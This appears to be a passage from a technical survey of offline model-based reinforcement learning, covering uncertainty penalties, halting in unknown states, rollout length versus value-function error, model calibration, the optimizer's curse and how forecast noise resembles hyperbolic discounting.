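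In the last two tasks, the recorded robots had been running straight ahead, so the agent had to move in ways the data didn't cover to earn the new reward. The penalty was decisive in those tasks but made no difference to the half-cheetah's ordinary running. On the jumping task, penalising the model's true error worked no better than penalising MOPO's estimate of it. A penalty can also hurt performance. On one hopper dataset, MOPO scored 23.7, while MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0.

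### Halting in unknown territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It treats a state-action pair as known if the model is guaranteed to misplace at most a share α of the probability over next states. For known pairs, the planner uses the model unchanged. Every other pair leads to an added state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every step there. In the experiments, a pair counts as unknown if the predictions of any two of four models differ by more than a threshold.

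Suppose rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, κ equals R_max, the agent knows where tasks start, and the planner finds the best policy in the altered model. The agent then loses at most

4γR_max α/(1−γ)² + (2R_max/(1−γ)) × E[γᵀ]

compared with the best possible policy. T is the number of steps before that best policy first takes an unknown action. The first term comes from model error on known ground and grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma. The second is the cost of refusing to go further. At γ = 0.99, if the best policy needs an unknown action after 100 steps, this cost can reach 37 per cent of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. After 500 steps it is below 1 per cent. Accepting a larger α makes more pairs known and so delays T, but it raises the first term. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can do much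 better, because the data don't show what lies in the unknown region.

They also ran the same planner in an unaltered model. On three of four simulated robots, its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests the policy had begun to exploit the model. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily.

On twelve standard datasets MOReL averaged 64.4, against 36.6 for MOPO, but its rule for unknown states may not be the reason. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that MOReL's released code omits the HALT state and uses a different penalty from the published one. MOReL also trains its policy by a different method from MOPO's, and its scores come from a later version of the datasets, in which the recorded behaviour is better.

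### A discount that applies only where data are scarce

Adding a chance p at each step that the task ends, with no reward afterwards, is the same as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−p), because γ can be read as a survival probability.

MOReL sets p to 0 in known states and 1 elsewhere, so the discount factor is γ on the ring road and zero in a lane the robot has never seen. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise equates truncating a rollout at an uncertain state, and counting nothing after it, with planning with a HALT state that has zero reward. MACURA and Infoprop also stop rollouts early, but they still use a value function to estimate the return after that point.

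What happens after the end matters only when p varies, because the agent can then choose whether to go where p is high. The robot that gets −1 for each minute of standing still would prefer a HALT state with zero reward, so it might drive into an unknown lane to escape a traffic jam. HALT therefore has to be at least as bad as anything that could really happen.

MOPO's penalty is milder because the rollout continues. The agent can take a few steps where the model is unsure, then return to familiar states, and it is penalised only for the unsure steps.

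To compare the methods, suppose the robot gets 100 points on delivery and the evaluation discount factor is 0.99 per minute. The ring road takes 20 minutes, and the robot knows it well. The model predicts that the route through the old town takes 15 minutes, but the sixth to tenth minutes are in lanes the robot has never driven. One of these lanes is a dead end, so the trip would actually take 40 minutes. The robot could also deliver a small parcel nearby in 5 minutes for 30 points. The penalty is 2 points for each unfamiliar minute.

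| Plan | Predicted, γ = 0.99 | Predicted, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 with penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 81.8 | 12.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Old town | 86.0 | 20.6 | 76.7 | 66.9 |
| Small parcel | 28.5 | 17.7 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

Without a penalty, the robot chooses the old town and loses about 15 points. Lowering γ doesn't help, because at any discount factor below 1 the robot prefers the route that seems shorter. At γ = 0.9, the ring road also scores lower than the small parcel, although the robot predicts that route correctly. This is the coarseness that Hu and colleagues saw in low discount factors. The penalty lowers only the old town's score, so the robot makes the right choice.

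This example favours the penalty. If the unfamiliar lanes had been at the far end of a longer route, a lower γ would have helped too. If the lane had been open, the penalised robot would have given up about 4 points on every trip and never found out that it was open. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine, however good the second is. An agent without a penalty, trained to adapt to what it observes, tries the second machine and then settles on the better one. It loses a little reward on the trial if the second machine is worse.

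### How large λ should be

MOPO's bound gives a value for λ. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and u is the share of probability that the model may misplace, then c is r_max/(1−γ) and

λ = γr_max/(1−γ)

This is 9r_max at γ = 0.9 and 99r_max at γ = 0.99. The penalty for uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon, because one wrong step can lose the agent all the reward that would have followed. If nearby states always have similar values, λ can instead depend on how steeply value changes between them.

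The model's error doesn't appear in the formula because u already accounts for it. When an agent estimates probabilities by counting, the typical error falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a street the robot has driven 100 times should carry a tenth of the penalty of one it has driven once. With a good u, the penalty shrinks automatically as data accumulate, whereas a designer who relies on a low discount factor has to raise it.

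An agent that applied the formula literally would be extremely cautious. At γ = 0.99, a plan with one percentage point more uncertainty at every step would have to earn 0.99r_max more per step to be worth choosing. Yu and colleagues tuned λ, using values from 0.5 to 5 on the standard datasets. These values are not directly comparable with the formula's because their u is a standard deviation, not a share of probability.

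### Tuning the penalty and the rollout length together

The formula's λ depends on the discount factor and not on the number of simulated steps. In practice the two settings can interact, because a longer rollout gives the policy more chances to reach states where the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose λ, the rollout length (up to 50 steps), the number of models and the measure of uncertainty for each of twelve datasets. The average score rose from 34.2 with MOPO's original settings to 65.2. Some of the results were:

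| Robot and data | Steps | λ | Tuned score | MOPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 42 | 37.3 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 43 | 39.1 | 105.8 | 24.9 |
| Hopper, mixed | 5 | 5.9 | 90.8 | 66.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 37 | 1.0 | 97.1 | 46.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 6 | 5.9 | 45.7 | 46.5 |

Long rollouts with heavy penalties worked best on two of the hopper datasets, which fits the idea that a penalty makes long rollouts safer. But the walker did well with long rollouts and a light penalty, and rollouts of five or six steps worked best on other datasets. The values of λ also apply to different measures of uncertainty with different scales, so they don't provide a rule for setting λ from the rollout length.

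Much of the gain didn't require a separate search for each dataset. With 20-step rollouts on every dataset, and λ adjusted automatically during training to keep the penalty near a fixed target, the average score was 49.0. This is still 43 per cent above the score of MOPO, whose designers tuned it for each dataset by testing policies in the real task, which someone with only a fixed dataset can't do.

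Lu and colleagues offer an explanation for why long rollouts can work. They loaded each simulated state into the physics simulator and compared the model's next prediction with the simulator's. On average the error grew along the rollout, but within a single rollout it came in spikes, and the model was accurate again between them. The rollout was still off the course the real robot would have taken, but it had reached other states where the model's predictions were good, and the agent could still learn from those. This is a reason to penalise the inaccurate steps rather than end the rollout at the first one.

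Penalties did less well in later work. Ni and colleagues, whose agent can simulate hundreds of steps, found that on the standard robot tasks a small penalty barely changed the agent's average score and a large one lowered it considerably.

### Does the uncertainty estimate find the errors?

A penalty protects the agent only if the uncertainty estimate u is high where the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this with policies trained to exploit the model, since those policies encounter the errors that matter most. They measured the rank correlation between each estimate and the true one-step error. A correlation of 1 means that the estimate ranks the predictions in exactly the order of their errors.

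| Measure of uncertainty | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and predicted randomness combined | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MOReL's largest disagreement | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| MOPO's largest standard deviation | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| M2AC's comparison of one model with the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The low figures for M2AC's measure agree with the later criticism in the MACURA paper. On the half-cheetah, Lu and colleagues found that the best measure had a correlation of 0.82 on recordings of other policies but only 0.61 on the exploiting policies, so the estimate was less reliable in the situations a planner tends to steer toward.

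The measures were better at detecting wrong predictions than at detecting states far from the data. This is useful for a penalty because a model can make correct predictions about situations its data doesn't cover. Penalising unfamiliarity itself would make an agent avoid those situations needlessly.

### Recalibrating a model before planning

Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the stated uncertainty is the right size. One can check this by finding the 90th percentile of the model's predicted distribution for each outcome and counting how often the outcome falls below it, which should be 90 per cent of the time. Repeating the count for other percentiles gives a *reliability curve*, which is a diagonal line if the model is calibrated.

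Malik and colleagues use the same comparison to correct the model. They train the model on part of the data and use the rest to fit a function that converts predicted probabilities into observed frequencies. If outcomes stay below the model's 90 per cent mark only 70 per cent of the time, the function relabels it as the 70 per cent mark. The planner then maximises expected reward under the corrected distributions, without applying a penalty.

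In one test, the agent ordered perishable goods for a supermarket, using sales records for 100 products. It planned five days ahead, placed the first day's order and planned again. Spoiled units and units of unmet demand counted equally against it. Recalibration cut the total from 20,506 units to 16,793. Without recalibration, the agent wasted less food but ran out of stock about twice as often. A simple rule of stocking one and a half times the expected demand resulted in a total of 25,516 units.

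Recalibration also helped on three simulated control tasks, most clearly on the half-cheetah, where the agent approached the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half the data the previous leading method needed.

Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the right value for a fixed policy. That result concerns averages, but a planner has to compare particular actions. They acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can still plan well if it ranks the actions correctly, and that recalibration can leave the forecasts too vague to be useful. Their correction applies to single-step predictions, and their inventory test had a horizon of at most five days.

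### Uncertainty deep into a rollout

Calibration tends to get worse along a rollout. The hospital-records model in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* gave probabilities that broadly matched actual frequencies, but its calibration error generally grew with the number of simulated steps.

Singh found a much larger problem in RWM-U, the four-legged robot system that uses the spread of five predictors as its penalty. The spread was far too small. In the released model, 16 per cent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the forecast at the first step and 4.6 per cent over 100 steps, instead of about 68 per cent. Correcting this would mean multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step and by 31 over 100. The spread still ranked errors well over 100 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and did so better than counting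 steps.

How much this matters depends on how the designer uses the spread. MOPO's bound penalises each simulated step for its own error, so a larger λ could make up for much of the shortfall at the first step. The growing gap at later steps is between the spread and all the error accumulated so far, which a one-step penalty isn't meant to measure. A designer who treats the spread as the distance between the rollout and reality, for example to decide when to stop, would be badly misled. Singh trained no policies, so the effect on an agent's decisions is unknown.

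Part of the cause is that, after each rollout step, RWM-U gives all five predictors their average prediction as the next input, so they can't drift apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. The predictors also share most of their network. In a small test with models that Singh trained himself, five predictors with fully separate networks reached 60 per cent coverage, compared with 46 per cent for five that shared a network.

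The standard deviations that the predictors output were even worse, more than 1,800 times smaller than the error at one step. The training procedure rewards shrinking them to zero. A penalty based on these outputs, like MOPO's, would have almost no effect in this system.

Singh also tried multiplying the spread by a separate factor for each rollout length. On the released model, this restored the share of outcomes within one standard deviation to the expected level. But over 100 steps, only 84 per cent of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95 per cent, because very large errors were more common than in a bell curve. On recordings that the models had not trained on, the factors worked on average but often failed in individual cases.

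Rescaling the penalty can't help when the predictors agree on a wrong answer, as they did in the image-based models that Berger and colleagues tested. A penalty based on disagreement would be no larger for such a rollout than for an accurate one, whatever the value of λ.

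## What short simulations cost

When a rollout stops after H steps, the value estimate V for its last state covers all later rewards and enters the estimated return with a weight of γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. If rewards are steady, γᴴ is also the share of the estimated return that comes from V. At γ = 0.99, that share is 95 per cent after 5 simulated steps, 90 per cent after 10, 53 per cent after 64 and 8 per cent after 256. An agent that simulates only five steps because its model is unreliable therefore gets almost all of its estimate from its value function.

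If V is wrong by ε at the last state of an H-step rollout, the estimated return is wrong by γᴴε. Overestimates are more harmful than underestimates because the policy learns to seek out states that V overrates and avoid those it underrates. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states in the rollout. The states nearest the end are affected most because the error is discounted over fewer steps.

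An agent that keeps acting in the world can correct these overestimates, as well as errors in its model, but an offline agent can't. Such corrections may be why MBPO learned well even from one-step rollouts.

### Failure with a perfect model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how short rollouts create value errors that an offline agent can't correct. Suppose the delivery robot trains offline on three-minute rollouts that start from recorded positions, and an industrial estate lies exactly three minutes from the nearest one. Some rollouts end at the estate, but none continues from it. The robot uses the estate's predicted value to train its predictions for the streets that lead there, but it never trains its prediction for the estate itself. If the value network happens to give the estate a 0, meaning no more standing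 still, when the true value is −20, the robot will learn to drive there.

Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if a rollout can reach it on the last step but no policy can reach it sooner. The error at such a state can also grow, because one network produces all the estimates. When the estimates for the nearby streets rise, the estate's may rise too, which raises the streets' again.

They reproduced this in a simple task in which an agent moves a point around a plane. The agent simulated 10 steps of the 30-step task, using the true rules. Its policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to aim for places it had not tried, and after about 160 rounds its performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge of its reach. When the researchers corrected the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent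 of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

They then ran tests on standard offline datasets, replacing the learned model with the physics simulator. MOPO, MOReL and similar methods base their penalties on uncertainty about the model, so with an exact model the penalties are zero and the methods become identical. The table shows scores for MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and RAVL, which Sims and colleagues designed to fix the problem.

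| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
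| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With an exact model, MOBILE's score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets. The half-cheetah was largely unaffected. It is the only one of these robots whose task doesn't end early if it falls, so following a mistaken value estimate may lower its score less.

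Switching to an exact model removes both the model's error and the penalty, so these results show that the penalty had been preventing a failure that model error did not cause, not that accuracy itself does harm. Sims and colleagues found the same failure when they kept the learned model for the walker and removed the penalty, with value estimates rising past 10 billion. At γ = 0.99, real returns of that size would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but rewards in the model averaged 3.96, the same as in the real task. The error therefore came from the value function, not from the model's reward predictions.

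RAVL keeps rollouts of one or five steps. It trains a set of value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates. The estimates tend to be similar for states the functions have trained on and to differ for edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest mainly reduces the values of edge-of-reach states, where caution is needed.

Sims and colleagues suggest that earlier penalties worked partly by accident, because models disagree most in states far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so the overlap is only partial. They point out that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, which leaves little model error for a penalty to correct. They kept a penalty on model disagreement for tasks with camera images because it improved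 RAVL's results.

### Diminishing returns with good value estimates

A longer rollout helps little if the value function is already accurate. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* on agents that keep acting in the world. They used *value expansion*, which trains the agent on returns estimated from rollouts instead of adding each simulated step to its practice data. They compared rollouts of 0 to 30 steps on five simulated control tasks, using either a learned model or the physics simulator as an exact model.

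When agents used the longer estimates to train their value functions, performance peaked at five steps or fewer. Even with the exact model, final performance was at most about 20 per cent higher than without rollouts. The learned model did only slightly worse than the exact one on most tasks. On four small video games, tested with rollouts of up to ten steps, longer rollouts didn't help even with the exact model.

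Longer rollouts also slowed training. With the exact model, training on Hopper took 20 minutes without rollouts, five and a half hours with 5-step rollouts and about 30 hours with 30-step rollouts. A model-free method called Retrace, which uses recorded sequences of real steps instead of simulated ones, performed about as well as the learned model and was up to 15 times faster at five steps.

Palenicek and colleagues tested several explanations for why gains level off as rollouts get longer. Longer rollouts made individual training targets much more variable, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. But gains levelled off in the same way when they used a policy without randomness, and when they averaged up to 30 rollouts per target. On a pendulum task, changing the discount factor made no difference either. The average target was nearly the same at every rollout length, which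 means that the value function was already about right on average, so longer rollouts could help little.

Another kind of value expansion improves the agent's policy by calculating how a small change to each action would affect the whole simulated sequence. Over long sequences, these calculated effects can become enormous and make learning unstable. On the half-cheetah, this began at 3 steps with the exact model and at 20 with the learned one. The more accurate model therefore did not allow longer rollouts, perhaps because the learned model, a neural network, smooths over the sudden changes when a foot hits the ground.

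Palenicek and colleagues left out Dyna-style agents because they considered it obvious that such agents benefit from a perfect model. Sims and colleagues' results show that this isn't true of an offline agent that keeps its rollouts short. The two studies are otherwise consistent. An agent that keeps gathering data corrects its value function, so ε stays small and simulating extra steps helps little. Offline, ε can grow without limit, and even a perfect five-step simulation reduces its effect by only 5 per cent.

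### Simulating hundreds of steps

RAVL deals with value errors by making the value estimates pessimistic. Ni and colleagues instead simulate so far ahead that the final value estimate has little weight. Their agent, NEUBAY, is built to adapt to what it observes, as in their example of the two slot machines, and uses no uncertainty penalty.

Ni and colleagues train 128 models and keep the 100 most accurate. NEUBAY treats each of these as a possible version of the world and, unlike MBPO, uses the same model throughout a rollout. The policy has a memory of the whole episode, so it can learn to work out which version of the world it is in and adjust its behaviour.

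Ni and colleagues' rollouts can start at any point in the recorded data and run until the episode ends, unless the models disagree too much. The threshold is the highest disagreement measured on any recorded step before the policy is trained. MACURA uses a similar test, but its threshold is normally lower and it never simulates more than ten steps.

The models use layer normalisation to keep errors from growing too quickly. It limits how far a single prediction can move the state, so the predicted state can drift from its starting point at most in proportion to the number of steps. Ni and colleagues tested this with models from six datasets, running each on three kinds of recorded action sequences without stopping for uncertainty. The largest errors grew explosively in 16 of the 18 combinations without layer normalisation, and in none with it.

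On 21 of the 23 datasets with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. The longest rollouts on those datasets lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps.

Ni and colleagues then shortened the rollouts, either by lowering the disagreement threshold or by fixing the length. The table shows average scores on two collections of walking-robot datasets (D4RL and NeoRL), on robot-hand tasks, and on mazes that a four-legged ant must cross. The last two columns leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored near zero at every setting.

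| When rollouts end | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Robot hand | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the highest disagreement in the data | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| After 256 steps (32 for the hand) | 70.6 | 62.8 | 35.8 | 33.2 |
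| After 10 steps | 24.8 | 23.2 | 20.6 | 36.5 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 | 14.5 | 2.4 | 14.6 |

With the threshold at the 90th percentile, rollouts lasted roughly one to ten steps, much as in earlier methods. The agent scored 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets in the table, and its value estimates were far higher than its actual returns. Performance fell least on the half-cheetah, as in Sims and colleagues' experiment.

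Short rollouts can still work offline when a method is pessimistic about either the model or the value function, as MOBILE and RAVL are. NEUBAY depends on long rollouts because it is much less pessimistic. It still has some pessimism, since its usual training method, REDQ, takes the lower of two value estimates. Replacing REDQ with SAC reduced the D4RL average to about 70, and shortening the rollouts as well reduced it to about 24, so most of the benefit came from the length of the rollouts.

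Other parts of the design mattered less on the walking robots. Using 20 models instead of 100 lowered the D4RL average to 71.6, and using 5 lowered it to 65.9. Removing memory lowered the D4RL average to 75.8 but raised the NeoRL average slightly, to 66.8. But memory was essential in the mazes, where the average without it was 1.3, probably because the agent has to remember what it has learned about the layout.

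NEUBAY also relied heavily on real data, despite its long rollouts. In each round of training, the designer sets the relative weight of recorded and simulated steps. Earlier methods commonly give recorded steps a weight of 5 per cent, but this often worked badly for NEUBAY. Its best settings were mostly between 50 and 80 per cent, and 95 per cent in the mazes.

### Where NEUBAY did badly

NEUBAY had the highest average score of any method on 7 of 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on three. But on every group of tasks, at least one pessimistic method had a better overall average:

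| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant mazes | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The gap was largest in the mazes. In the two large ones, NEUBAY scored 0.0 and 0.5, while LEQ, a method that learns deliberately low value estimates, scored about 60. The simulated ant gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and Ni and colleagues found that it often stayed near the start or ran into walls. The agent learns nothing from a long rollout that never reaches the reward. The ants in the recorded data also kept to narrow corridors, so the models had little information about the rest of the maze. In the smallest maze, lowering the threshold to a stricter 90th percentile raised the score from 66.1 to 86.0 on one dataset but reduced it from 74.4 to 40.4 on the other.

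Narrow data caused problems elsewhere too. Ni and colleagues sorted the 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how many different situations it covered. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, 5 of the 11 with poor behaviour, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality but narrow coverage. They suggest that the models don't represent the possible worlds well enough when the data are narrow. If all 100 models make the same mistake outside the data, a longer rollout exposes the policy to more of it.

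Adding a penalty greatly raised the score on some of these tasks. On the hopper, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 with the medium dataset and from 24.5 to 48.2 with the random dataset. When the robot hand learned to handle a pen from human demonstrations, the score rose from 20.8 to 35.9. The best values of λ were 0.2, 0.04 and 1.0 respectively, measured relative to the average disagreement in the data.

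No single penalty improved results on every task. On the D4RL robots, λ = 0.2 gave an average of 80.4, about the same as with no penalty, while λ = 1 gave 73.1 and λ = 5 gave 57.4. In the mazes, every penalty reduced the average, from 43.2 to 12.0 or less. A designer would therefore need a way to tell in advance which tasks call for a penalty.

The reported scores also depend on tuning. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the weight on real data and one of the learning rates by testing policies in the real task, as the designers of MOPO and other competing methods did. Ni and colleagues suggest reintroducing penalties where safety is critical.

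### Balancing model error against value error

Suppose the simulated reward at step k is wrong by at most eₖ and the value estimate at the end of the rollout by at most ε. Simulating one more step adds an error of up to γᴴe_H, but it also reduces the contribution of the value error from γᴴε to γᴴ⁺¹ε. The extra step is worth taking as long as

e_H < (1 − γ)ε

At γ = 0.99, if the value function can be wrong by 50, simulating another step helps as long as the next simulated reward is wrong by less than 0.5. If the value function can be wrong by only 1, the reward error must be less than 0.01.

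The best rollout length under this rule depends on how fast the model's errors grow. If the reward error starts at 0.001 and grows by 10 per cent per step, the best length is 25 steps for a value error of 1, 42 for an error of 5 and 66 for an error of 50. Halving the model's error adds about seven steps in each case. The rule assumes that the value function is equally accurate wherever the rollout ends. In practice, it is likely to be less accurate in unfamiliar states, which is a reason to end the rollout before reaching them.

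This balance explains why the best simulation length can differ so much between agents with similar models. Palenicek and colleagues' agents had good value functions and gained nothing from simulating beyond five steps, while NEUBAY, whose value function tends to overestimate, needed hundreds of steps. The same balance fits Wissmann and colleagues' result on cart-pole, where long rollouts gave better estimates than bootstrapped values. Measuring only the model's error is therefore not enough to determine how far an agent should simulate.

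The error eₖ also depends on where the rollout is, so a fixed length suits some rollouts better than others. On the walker's medium dataset, NEUBAY scored 60.2 with rollouts of 256 steps and 106.4 when it stopped them based on disagreement. On the NeoRL hopper's low-quality dataset, however, the fixed length scored higher, 39.4 against 30.3. On average, a fixed length gave most of the benefit of long rollouts, and stopping for uncertainty improved scores further.

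Evidence against long fixed-length rollouts, such as MBPO's failure at 500 steps, is weaker evidence against rollouts that stop when the model becomes unsure. When Frauenknecht and colleagues extended MBPO's rollouts to 100 steps, the simulated states spread widely, unlike those in Infoprop's long rollouts.

A strict uncertainty test can end a rollout after a few steps, when the value estimate still has almost its full weight. The rollout also ends where the models disagree, and the value function may be inaccurate there too. This could be another reason why MACURA became unstable when its threshold was too low.

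Some methods adjust the balance automatically. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) averages estimates from rollouts of different lengths, much as Xiao and colleagues' method does. In a test on the half-cheetah, with models trained for 10 to 100 passes through the data, the 2022 method gave longer rollouts more weight as the model became more accurate.

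Uncertainty penalties also affect the best rollout length. Ni and colleagues discuss ADM-v2, a 2026 method that subtracts such a penalty while simulating all 1,000 steps of an episode, so it needs no value estimate at the end. Long rollouts helped ADM-v2 most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could make it worse when the penalty was light. MOReL could also simulate up to 500 steps. Ni and colleagues attribute this to its HALT state, which leaves no value estimate to inflate in uncertain regions.

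A designer can also look further ahead without chaining as many predictions. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) trains a model to predict the result of several actions at once. With five actions per prediction, a 100-step rollout would need 20 predictions instead of 100, which leaves fewer chances for errors to compound. The model in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) directly predicts the state any number of steps ahead. It learns long jumps by bootstrapping from shorter ones, so errors can still build up during training. The method caps very long jumps to keep learning stable.

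## Whether a reasoner that knows its own uncertainty should look less far ahead

Many planners treat a single learned model as if it were certainly right, and a short horizon limits the damage when it is wrong. A Bayesian agent instead assigns a probability to every model that might be true, updates those probabilities as data arrive, and averages each plan's return over all the models. If it does this correctly, it already gives distant predictions the right weight, so on this view it doesn't need a short horizon, which compensates for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

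### The argument for keeping the full horizon

Suppose the agent's probabilities are correct, meaning that worlds like the one it faces turn up as often as it expects. Then the plan with the highest average return over its models also has the highest expected return in reality. Any plan that a shorter horizon would produce is already among the plans being compared, so it can't do better on average, though it may do better in a particular case if the world turns out to be an unlikely one.

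Suppose the delivery robot must choose between two routes of twelve streets each. It has driven every street on the first route three times and has never met a jam there. It knows the second route well, and each street on it jams on 15 per cent of trips. A planner that treats the observed jam rates as the true ones expects no jams on the first route and 1.8 on the second.

A Bayesian robot also uses its *prior*, which is what it believed before it had any data about these streets. Streets in this city jam on 30 per cent of trips on average, and the robot counts this as ten imaginary trips with three jams. After three clear trips, it expects a jam on 3 trips in 13, or 23 per cent. It therefore expects 2.8 jams on the first route and takes the second. A shorter horizon would not have corrected the first planner, which prefers the untested route even when it compares only the first street of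 each.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general form of this mistake in 2006 and named it the *optimizer's curse*. An agent estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated.

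Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average. The table shows the average overestimate when the true values are further apart. It uses the figures in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because the original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

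| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | – |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Noisier estimates make the curse worse. With a gap of 2, doubling the noise raises the average overestimate from 0.21 to 1.08 and lowers the chance of choosing the best option from 92 to 73 per cent. Long-range forecasts are usually noisier, so an agent that compares distant rewards is more exposed to the curse.

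The Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the prior. If true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors, then half the variance in the estimates is noise. On average, the highest of three estimates is 1.2 and the option behind it is worth 0.6, so halving every estimate removes the bias.

But halving every estimate doesn't change their order, so the agent no longer expects too much but still makes the same choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats an accurate estimate of the winner's value and a low loss from the choice as separate goals, and shows that the best correction depends on which goal the decision-maker has. Shrinking can change the decision when some estimates are noisier than others, for example when one reward is near and another is far away.

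### Forecast noise that looks like impatience

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) calculates how much an agent should shrink forecasts at each distance. The agent is perfectly patient, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Let u be the true value of a reward t steps away. The agent's prior is the distribution of such rewards, which has mean μ and variance σᵤ². The agent simulates the future to get a forecast s, which equals u plus noise. The noise has mean zero and variance σₑ²t, which grows in proportion to the delay.

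If both the prior and the noise follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each source of information by one over its variance. The weight on the forecast is therefore

(1/σₑ²t) / (1/σₑ²t + 1/σᵤ²) = 1/(1 + αt), with α = σₑ²/σᵤ²

and the agent's best estimate of the reward is μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αt).

If μ is 0, the agent multiplies each forecast by 1/(1 + αt). To an observer who knows the true values, the agent seems to discount the future. Psychologists call this pattern *hyperbolic discounting* and use it to describe the choices of people and animals. The table compares hyperbolic discounting with an ordinary discount factor that gives the same weight at the first step.

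| Weight on a reward | 1 step away | 10 steps away | 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, α = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Hyperbolic, α = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Discount factor γ = 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.009 |

The hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, so this agent has no effective horizon in the usual sense. It considers the whole future but responds only weakly to its distant forecasts.

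The effect of the model's accuracy on the weights depends on how fast the noise grows. In Gabaix and Laibson's main case, the weight falls to a half after 1/α steps, so cutting the noise variance to a tenth makes that delay ten times as long. A constant discount factor would be right only if the variance grew exponentially, an assumption they call "heroic".

In an unstable system, though, prediction errors grow exponentially. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds fresh noise whose variance is a thousandth of the prior variance. If errors in the state carry over directly to the reward, the weight falls to a half after about 28 steps. Cutting the variance of the fresh noise to a tenth of that delays the halving only to about 40 steps. Far enough ahead, the weight falls by 17 per cent per step, as it would with a discount factor of 0.83.

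Shrinking also differs from discounting because it pulls forecasts towards the mean μ rather than zero. Suppose α is 0.1, and the robot forecasts 6 points for a parcel one minute away and 10 points for a parcel ten minutes away. If parcels are worth 0 on average, its shrunken estimates are 5.5 and 5.0, so it takes the nearer one. If they are worth 4 on average, the estimates are 5.8 and 7.0, so it takes the further one.

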